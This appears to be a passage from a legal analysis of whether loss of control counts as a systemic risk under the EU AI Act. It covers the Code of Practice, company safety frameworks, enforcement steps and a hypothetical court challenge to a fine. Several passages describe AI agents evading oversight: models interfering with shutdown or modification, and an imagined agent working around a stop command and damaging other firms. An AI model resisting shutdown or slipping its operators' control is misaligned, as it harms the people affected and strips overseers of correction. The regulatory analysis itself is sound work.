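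The negotiators' main legal argument was that the experts had confused deciding which models come under the stricter rules with deciding which risks providers must assess. Capabilities help to decide which models are covered. But once a model is covered, they argued, its provider must assess every risk to the five interests, whether or not the risk is related to the model's advanced capabilities. They compared this with the Digital Services Act, under which a platform's size decides whether it is covered, and its duties then extend to all the listed risks.

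The comparison fails because Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models. In the body of their letter, the negotiators quoted the part of the definition about the five interests, but their argument gives no effect to that first requirement. Any confusion of capabilities with risks was already in the legislators' definition before the experts began their work.

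They were right, though, that harms to fundamental rights can be systemic risks. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers negative effects on fundamental rights, and recital 110 mentions discrimination. Making the assessment of these risks wholly voluntary was hard to defend, because a provider could have complied fully with the Code without ever considering them.

The final Code partly answers the complaint. Signatories must look for risks of all five types, including discrimination, and report how they did it. They decide for themselves whether these risks are systemic, which they cannot do for the four specified risks. But Article 56(2) requires a code to identify types of systemic risk and does not forbid it from prioritising some. Under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a signatory that ignored serious discrimination by its model could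 still infringe Article 55.

Hacker and colleagues share the concern about fundamental rights but mostly criticise the Act. They warn that large-scale discrimination may fall outside the legal definition because the legislators tied systemic risk to the most advanced capabilities. If so, the experts could not have fixed the problem by adding discrimination to the list, because the Act excludes it.

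The third draft already treated weapons and loss of control as compulsory risks, and the eight negotiators who signed the letter did not ask the Commission to remove either. They complained at length about what the draft left out, so they would probably also have objected to an addition they thought did not belong under the Act. A court would give this little weight, but it makes it harder to claim that the experts added the two risks against the negotiators' wishes.

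### The adequacy finding and the signatures

On 1 August 2025, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, found the Code to be an adequate voluntary tool for showing compliance with the Act. The Commission tells providers that they "can rely on" the Code's safety and security chapter to meet their obligations for models with systemic risk (European Commission, 2025).

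The adequacy finding is limited evidence against the charge of overreach. The test under Article 56(6) is whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and a code that demanded more than the Act could still pass. The finding does show that neither the Commission nor the member states regarded the list of risks as a reason to reject the Code.

Ebers had warned that the Commission would approve the Code through an implementing act, a binding legal measure that would give the Code general validity throughout the EU. The Commission can do this under Article 56(6), but in August 2025 it only published its assessment, so it had not turned the four risks into rules for everybody.

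Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the first companies to sign the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the four risks, and not the chapters on transparency and copyright.

Article 3(65) matters much more for Meta. The Commission cannot hold the company to Appendix 1 of the Code, so if Meta declined to test a covered model for loss of control, the Commission would have to show from the Act itself that loss of control is a systemic risk. The Code would be at most evidence of what other companies and experts consider normal.

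### How signatories define loss of control

The signatories agreed to the Code's definition, but not all of their safety policies used it. These policies, which the Code calls frameworks, set out how a company decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

Google DeepMind came closest to the Code, in nearly the same words. Its September 2025 update to the *Frontier Safety Framework* added scenarios in which misaligned models interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. It measured the danger by capability, based on whether a model understood its situation and could evade oversight well enough that the company could no longer rule out the model undermining human control.

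xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 had a heading for loss of control but measured it mainly by honesty. The company's criterion for release was that a model should lie in fewer than half of the cases in a test called MASK, which checks whether models contradict what they believe when somebody puts pressure on them. This is a weak proxy. An agent can tell the truth about what it is doing and still be impossible to stop. It is also hard to reconcile with the Code, which requires tiers based on capabilities for this risk, whereas a rate of lying measures a tendency.

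OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, published before the final Code, had no category called loss of control. It tracked a model's ability to speed up AI research, and listed long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards as areas for further study. These are possible causes of loss of control, but a company can study them without asking how its staff would stop an agent that ignored their instructions.

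METR (2025) published a sample framework in August 2025 for developers that want to follow the Code. It covers the same four risks, plus any others that a developer identifies. It describes systemic risks as those that could foreseeably cause large-scale harm to any of the five interests. This description mentions neither the Union market nor high-impact capabilities. If companies copy this wording, the conditions in Article 3(65) that cause lawyers the most trouble may have almost no effect on the companies' daily work.

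### Which of the four belong on the list?

| Specified risk | Closest passage in recital 110 | How the Code differs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | CBRN risks, such as lower barriers to weapons | Barriers must fall "significantly"; accidents count as well as attacks | Inside the mandate |
| Cyber offence | Offensive cyber capabilities | Only large-scale, sophisticated attacks | Inside the mandate |
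| Harmful manipulation | Disinformation; effects on democratic processes | Also covers the persuasion of a few powerful people | Arguable |
| Loss of control | Unintended issues of control; models that copy themselves or train others | No minimum harm; causes other than misalignment | Inside the mandate, but the wording is too wide at the edges |

CBRN is the easiest of the four risks to justify. The experts narrowed the recital's wording by adding "significantly", which matches the requirement that the risk be much greater in the most capable models. They also included accidents, which goes beyond the recital's passage on weapons, but the recital mentions major accidents elsewhere. The only real difficulty is the requirement that the risk can spread through the value chain, and CBRN meets it if the requirement concerns the spread of the risk rather than of an infection.

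Cyber offence is almost as clear. Newer models succeed much more often in tests. A large cyber-attack can do direct economic damage in many countries at once, so cyber offence meets the market condition more easily than any other entry. The experts also limited the entry to large-scale, sophisticated attacks, which excludes ordinary crime that older tools already support.

Of the Code's four risks, manipulation has the weakest claim to be a systemic risk under the Act, though this has received little attention. A provider challenging one of the four would do best to choose it. Article 3(65) covers harm to fundamental rights and society as a whole, and the recital mentions false content and threats to democratic values, so a model that could swing an election would qualify. But the Code's entry also includes attempts to persuade "high-stakes decision-makers" through personalised targeting,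 which goes beyond the recital's concern with disinformation. Older models can already write propaganda, and Hugging Face argued that persuasion depends too much on context to be measured in the model alone.

Loss of control belongs on the Code's list for the most capable models, at least where they can act as agents. A reasonable provider should foresee serious damage from an agent that nobody can stop, and recital 110 refers to control problems. But the final definition omits the second draft's link to public safety. Read alone, it covers a model that ignores a stop command for ten minutes on an isolated test computer, which is not a systemic risk under Article 3(65).

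The experts largely fixed this by including a rule that, in cases of doubt, signatories are to interpret Appendix 1 in good faith in light of the Act's definitions of risk and systemic risk. A signatory could use that rule to disregard the ten-minute failure, unless the same fault could do serious harm elsewhere. The provider in Case B could not use it to avoid testing, because its customers were free to give the agent tools and access to other firms' systems.

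## How might an EU court decide?

Signatories of the Code have already promised to assess loss of control, so a legal dispute about it is more likely to involve a company that hasn't signed. For a court to decide the question, the Commission would have to act against that company, and the company would have to sue. The General Court would hear the case first, and the losing side could appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law.

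### What the Commission has done so far

The European Commission describes technical compliance dialogues with providers as its "first tool of choice", and the AI Office held such dialogues before it had the power to enforce the rules. In August 2026 the Office sent providers its first formal requests for information.

Sources disagree about the date of the AI Office's first requests for information. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had already received them. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) also places them in that week. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives Monday 24 August, which fits both reports.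 He is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, so he probably knows when the requests arrived. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn the following weekend, which may explain the later date.

The requests are binding, although lawyers could also dispute this because the AI Office titled them "Simple request for information". Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, nobody has to answer a "simple request", but that rule, in the new Article 75a, covers AI systems, not models. Requests to model providers rest on Article 91, which has no voluntary category. The provider "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. A provider that ignored a request because of its title might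 persuade a court to reduce the fine, but probably not to cancel it.

Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about the summer's incidents after the AI Office found that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The Commission was still reviewing the replies on 11 October, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which notes that a request does not establish a breach.

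### From a request to a fine

Under Article 92, the AI Office can itself evaluate the model if the replies are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission is building its own secure test environments for these evaluations, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Its draft rules on evaluations would have let it demand access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the infrastructure that hosts it, the law firm CMS reports. The final rules entered into force on 10 August 2026. They cover access to models, the choice of independent experts and the conduct of proceedings that may end in a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

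Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk only if, after an evaluation, it has a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at Union level. This is a higher standard than the one for the provider's own assessment, which must cover every "possible" systemic risk.

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. The provider can also offer commitments during talks about measures, and the Commission can make these binding and close the matter. Many disputes will probably end this way. A company facing a long investigation may well agree to run some tests for loss of control, and no judge would then have to decide whether Article 3(65) required them.

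A judgment on a fine is years away. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission asked the social network X for information in October 2023 and fined it EUR 120 million 26 months later, in December 2025. At the same pace, the first fine under Chapter V would come in about October 2028. The General Court took a little over two years to decide the first cases brought by platforms under the Digital Services Act, so it would rule on that fine around the beginning of 2031, and its judgment could then be appealed.

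### Which decisions a company can challenge

A company has two months, plus ten days that the Court's rules add for distance, to ask the General Court to annul a decision addressed to it. It can challenge decisions other than fines.

| Decision | What the provider would probably argue | Would the judges have to interpret Article 3(65)? |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | The request is too vague or too broad | Rarely |
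| Rejection of the claim that a model presents no systemic risks | The Commission misjudged the model | Yes, but any one systemic risk is enough to decide the case |
| Measure to reduce loss of control risk | The concern is not serious and substantiated | Yes |
| Fine for not assessing loss of control | The Act does not require the assessment | Yes, directly |

A challenge to a request can succeed. In *HeidelbergCement* (C-247/14 P, 2016), the Court of Justice annulled a long questionnaire that the Commission had sent to a cement maker during a cartel investigation, because the Commission had explained its suspicions too vaguely. That was a competition case, but a provider would rely on it if it thought the AI Office was requesting documents without a specific suspicion. A company that received its request on 24 August 2026 had until about 3 November to challenge it.

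The first judgment to discuss Article 3(65) may well come from a provider whose arguments have been rejected (the second row), because it can sue immediately, without waiting for an investigation. But the Court could decide that case without mentioning loss of control, because a model that posed a systemic risk of large cyber-attacks would still be classified as posing systemic risk.

The Commission had not published any fines under Chapter V by October 2026, when it was still reading the first replies to its requests. A company may already have challenged one of these requests without the challenge being public yet, because the Official Journal announces new actions only some weeks after companies file them. The Court of Justice has received at least one question about the AI Act, in *Yettel Bulgaria* (C-806/24), but it came from a dispute over a phone company's automated billing and does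 not concern systemic risk.

The question could also reach the Court of Justice through a national court. The firms in Case B might sue the provider for damages in Germany and argue that it had breached Article 55. They would need a rule of German law that lets them rely on that article, but they wouldn't need the Commission to act. If the German judges were unsure what Article 3(65) means, they could ask the Court of Justice, and the highest German court would normally have to.

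### Why the Code is hard to challenge

A company that objects to the Code's list of risks can't simply ask the General Court to annul the Code, because annulment is available only against acts that are meant to have binding legal effects, and the Code is voluntary.

The nearest precedent is *FBF* (C-911/19, 2021). The European Banking Authority had published guidelines on how banks should design and supervise products such as mortgages and current accounts. When the French banking supervisor announced that it would apply them, the French banking federation, FBF, sued in France, arguing that the authority had exceeded its powers. The Court of Justice held that nobody could bring an action to annul the guidelines, because they were not binding, but that it could still review their validity because a French court had asked it to. It strictly reviewed whether the authority had stayed within the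 powers the legislators gave it, and concluded that the authority had.

The Commission's Guidelines are in much the same position as the banking guidelines. The Code is less comparable, because no EU institution wrote it. However, *FBF* suggests that a court reviewing a fine would examine either text closely if the Commission had relied on it, and would ignore any part that went beyond the Act.

A company might instead challenge the Commission's finding that the Code is adequate. It would struggle to show that the finding changes its legal position, because a provider that hasn't signed the Code has the same duties as before. This became harder to show in 2026, when EU legislators wrote in a recital that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not give signatories a presumption of conformity.

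The same amending law removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity by an implementing act. Ebers had feared that the Commission would use this power to make the Code binding on everybody. Under the new text of Article 56(6), the Commission only assesses a code and publishes the result. The amending law does not change Article 56(9), which still lets the Commission adopt common rules if there is no adequate code, but there is currently an adequate code.

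The Commission also cannot rewrite the definition of systemic risk. The Act lists the provisions that the Commission may supplement or amend by delegated acts, which are binding rules that Parliament and the Council can block. The list includes the thresholds in Article 51 but not the definition in Article 3(65) or the obligations in Article 55.

A court would take that limit seriously, as *Meta* (T-55/24) and *TikTok* (T-58/24) show. Large platforms pay the Commission an annual fee for supervising them under the Digital Services Act, and the amount depends partly on how many users they have. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the decisions that set the two companies' fees, because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in those same decisions. The court held that the method was an essential element of the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated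 act. The judges did not find the method itself wrong, and they kept the fees in force for up to a year while the Commission corrected the mistake.

If the Commission relied only on the Code's list to fine a company for neglecting a danger, it would make a worse mistake than it made in *Meta* and *TikTok*. In those cases it had the power to make the rule but used the wrong form, whereas it has no power in any form to add a risk to Article 3(65).

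### How the judges would read the definition

EU judges interpret a provision by considering its wording, its context and the purpose of the law it belongs to. The Court of Justice used this formula in *Merck* (Case 292/82, 1983) and has repeated it ever since. Judges may prefer the reading that best serves the law's purpose, but only if the wording allows it.

The Act's purpose and context mostly favour the Commission on loss of control. The Act aims at a high level of protection, recital 110 mentions control problems, and Article 55 extends to the sources of systemic risks. The wording gives more mixed support, because a court cannot disregard the three requirements in Article 3(65).

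The judges would decide for themselves what the Act's requirements for a systemic risk mean. They do not defer to the Commission on questions of law, so its Guidelines would count only as far as the judges found the arguments in them convincing. On technical judgements, such as whether a test shows that a model evades its operators, they mostly ask whether the Commission made a manifest error.

This lighter review is still fairly demanding. In *Tetra Laval* (C-12/03 P, 2005), the Commission had blocked a merger between a maker of drinks cartons and a maker of machines for plastic bottles because it predicted that the new company would abuse its strength. The Court of Justice ruled against the Commission, holding that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it can support the conclusion. An EU court would review a prediction about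 how an AI agent might behave in a similar way.

Procedure also matters more when the judges defer on substance. In *Technische Universität München* (C-269/90, 1991), a university wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope duty-free. The Commission refused because a group of experts concluded that a European microscope was just as good. The Court found the decision invalid, because the university had no chance to put its case to the experts and nothing showed that they knew enough about the relevant science. A provider could likewise win against the AI Office without disproving the danger, if the Office has too few specialists to explain why it believes that a model might escape control. The Office had a team of 36 when enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a think tank that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose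 models by 2030.

The legal basis for a fine must be particularly clear. In *Könecke* (Case 117/83, 1984), about aid for storing beef, the Court held that even a penalty that isn't criminal needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis. But the law doesn't have to answer every question in advance. In *Evonik Degussa* (C-266/06 P, 2008), a chemical company fined for price-fixing argued that the law left the size of fines almost entirely to the Commission. The Court rejected this argument, partly because a prudent company can take legal advice and foresee roughly what it risks. Developers of advanced AI models can afford good lawyers, so the Court would expect them to read recital 110.

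### What Zalando and Amazon add

The two judgments closest to this question concern systemic risk under the Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Zalando, a German online fashion shop, was the first company to challenge its designation as a very large platform. It sells both its own goods and those of outside sellers, and argued that only about 30 million of its users counted, based on outside sellers' share of its sales. In *Zalando* (T-348/23), the General Court held in September 2025 that the Commission could count all of its users, about 83 million, because Zalando could not say which of them had seen the outside sellers' offers. The court also rejected the argument that the counting rules were too vague. It added that marketplaces can help sell dangerous or illegal products to a large part of the EU's population.

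In *Amazon* (T-367/23), decided in November 2025, Amazon challenged the law itself, arguing that the 45 million threshold violated its freedom to do business and other fundamental rights because online shops do not pose systemic risks. The General Court disagreed, holding that the legislators had wide discretion and made no manifest error in considering that a marketplace of that size could endanger society, for example by spreading illegal content. Both companies said they would appeal, so the judgments may not be final.

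These cases would help the Commission if a provider challenged the threshold of 10^25 operations. They also suggest that judges do not consider "systemic risk" too vague to support serious duties, although the Digital Services Act lists the systemic risks it covers, while Article 3(65) of the AI Act only defines the term.

*Zalando* and *Amazon* help less with loss of control. The companies disputed whether the rules covered them, which depended mainly on their number of users. A provider that refuses to assess loss of control accepts that the rules cover its model but disputes whether loss of control is a risk it must assess. Article 52(2) of the AI Act also lets a provider argue that its particular model presents no systemic risks. A court could therefore follow both judgments and still require the Commission to show that loss of control meets each part of the definition of systemic risk.

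The Digital Services Act refers to systemic risks "in the Union", while the AI Act refers to an impact "on the Union market". Palumbo doubts that this difference matters much in practice, because both laws rest on the EU's power over the internal market, and large risks to society affect that market at least indirectly. If the judges agreed, the Commission would have little trouble satisfying the market condition. But the judges would have to explain why the legislators used different words less than two years apart, because courts usually take different wording as a sign of different meaning.

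### An imagined fine

Suppose that the provider in Case B did not sign the Code. It released its model in September 2026, so it cannot use the transitional period for models released before August 2025. Its turnover is EUR 20 billion. In its risk assessment, the provider covers weapons and cyber-attacks thoroughly but writes only one sentence on loss of control, calling the subject speculative. After the agent damages the other firms, the AI Office asks for the assessment, then tests the model with similar tools. In three of 200 runs, the agent works around a stop command. The Commission fines the provider EUR 100 million, a sixth of the maximum, for negligently failing to assess a systemic risk. The provider asks the General Court to annul the decision.

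The company's lawyers would start with the text of Article 3(65), which lists interests and conditions but doesn't include loss of control. Only recital 110 mentions it, in a few words that the legislators attribute to international approaches. They would argue that a company should not have to pay EUR 100 million because of a phrase in a preamble.

Next, they would go through the conditions. They would say that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models, because misalignment also occurs in weak ones, and that damage to a few firms is not a significant impact on a market of 450 million people. They would add that nothing spread along the value chain, because the firms the agent damaged were not customers.

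The provider would also argue that the definition is too uncertain to support a fine, and it could cite Carey. He argues that the Act uses systemic risk as a stand-in for uncertainty about what these models might do, and that it leaves private companies to work out what the concept contains. The provider would say it is unfair to leave that decision to companies and then fine one of them for deciding wrongly. But Carey does not conclude that these models should go unregulated, so his argument only partly supports the provider's case.

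The provider's last argument would be that it is being judged with hindsight. The three failures out of 200 come from tests that the AI Office ran after the damage. When the provider released its model, all the known incidents had happened during hacking exercises.

The Commission's lawyers would reply that the fine is for failing to assess the risk, not for causing the damage or even for misjudging the risk. Article 55 covers "possible" systemic risks and their sources, and a provider that had tested its agent for a few weeks and concluded that the risk was small would have had a strong defence. Palumbo reads Article 55 as giving providers some discretion over which of the risks they find they must reduce. That would help a company that had assessed loss of control and then done little about it, but not one that never made the assessment.

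The Commission would reply that the conditions are met because only an advanced model could have done this, and the same fault in other customers' agents could have cost billions of euros.

The Commission would also have a good answer if the provider argued that the law was too uncertain. By September 2026, the provider could have read the recital, the Commission's page that lists loss of control among the systemic risks, and the Code that most of its competitors had signed. It could also have asked the AI Office. AI agents had broken into Hugging Face only two months earlier, which was a further warning. Apart from the Act itself, none of these texts binds the provider, but together they make it hard to claim that nobody could have known.

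The Commission could weaken its case by relying only on the recital and the Code. Its officials may find it easier to cite these and write that loss of control is "recognised" as a systemic risk than to explain how it meets the parts of the definition on the market and the value chain. Judges assess a decision on the reasons in it, and the Commission generally can't add missing ones in court.

### Three possible rulings

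The General Court could take three views of the definition. The percentages below are rough forecasts based on personal judgement, not calculation, and they apply only if the judges reach the question.

| Ruling | What the Commission has to show | Result in the imagined case | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recital settles it | That the model is covered and the provider did not assess loss of control | Infringement | 20% |
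| Each condition must be met for this model | Also a plausible path from this kind of model to serious harm that meets all three conditions | Probably infringement | 70% |
| Loss of control is outside the definition | Nothing would be enough | Fine annulled | 10% |

The first ruling would be the simplest to apply. Every provider of a covered model would have to assess loss of control, and none could argue that its model was an exception. Some judges may favor it, since the legislators wrote the recital to explain this definition and, under *Amazon*, legislators may treat a whole class of companies as risky. But it would give the recital more force than the case law allows, because it would waive conditions in the binding text. It would also produce silly results in some cases, such as a duty to plan for the escape of a chatbot that has no tools.

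The third ruling would require the judges to say that an agent shutting down hospitals against everyone's wishes does not threaten public security, or that the cause of the shutdown matters although the article doesn't mention causes. They could rule this way if they were determined to read the law as narrowly as possible because it carries heavy fines. The Commission is more likely to lose under the second ruling. The judges might accept that loss of control can be a systemic risk but find that the evidence about this model was insufficient when the provider released it.

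The second ruling is the most likely because EU courts ordinarily check each element of a definition against the facts and use recitals to support a conclusion that the article already allows. It also suits a court that is facing a new technology for the first time and would rather not set a rule for every future model.

Much then depends on what the Commission has to prove. A strict standard would require it to show that this particular model posed a systemic risk when the provider released it. A provider could then protect itself by not running the tests. A lighter standard would require the Commission to show, from what was known at the time, that models of this kind could plausibly cause harm that meets all three conditions. The provider could then explain why its model was different. The lighter standard fits the word "possible" in Article 55 much better, and about three quarters of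 the 70% should go to it.

Under that version, the provider in Case B would probably lose, because customers could run its model as an agent with access to company networks. A provider whose chatbot had no tools, and could not easily be given any, would probably win. The Commission would need much stronger grounds if it had ordered the provider to withdraw the model, since Article 93 requires a serious and substantiated concern and judges review drastic measures more closely.

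The Commission's position would be stronger under each ruling if the provider in Case A had instead never checked whether its model helps people make biological weapons. The harm to public health is obvious, the recital describes the danger in detail, and a pandemic would disrupt the whole market. A court would probably have to adopt the German reading of the value chain clause to exclude this risk, and the chance of that seems to be 5% or less.

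Even a provider that lost on the law might not pay the full EUR 100 million. The General Court can reduce a fine as it sees fit, and there is some tradition of leniency when the law is new. In 2014 the Commission found that Motorola had broken competition law by seeking an injunction against Apple over a patent that phone makers have to use, but it imposed no fine, partly because no EU court had yet ruled on the question. The provider in Case B would ask for the same treatment, and would have a better claim for a model released in 2025 than for one released after the summer of 2026.
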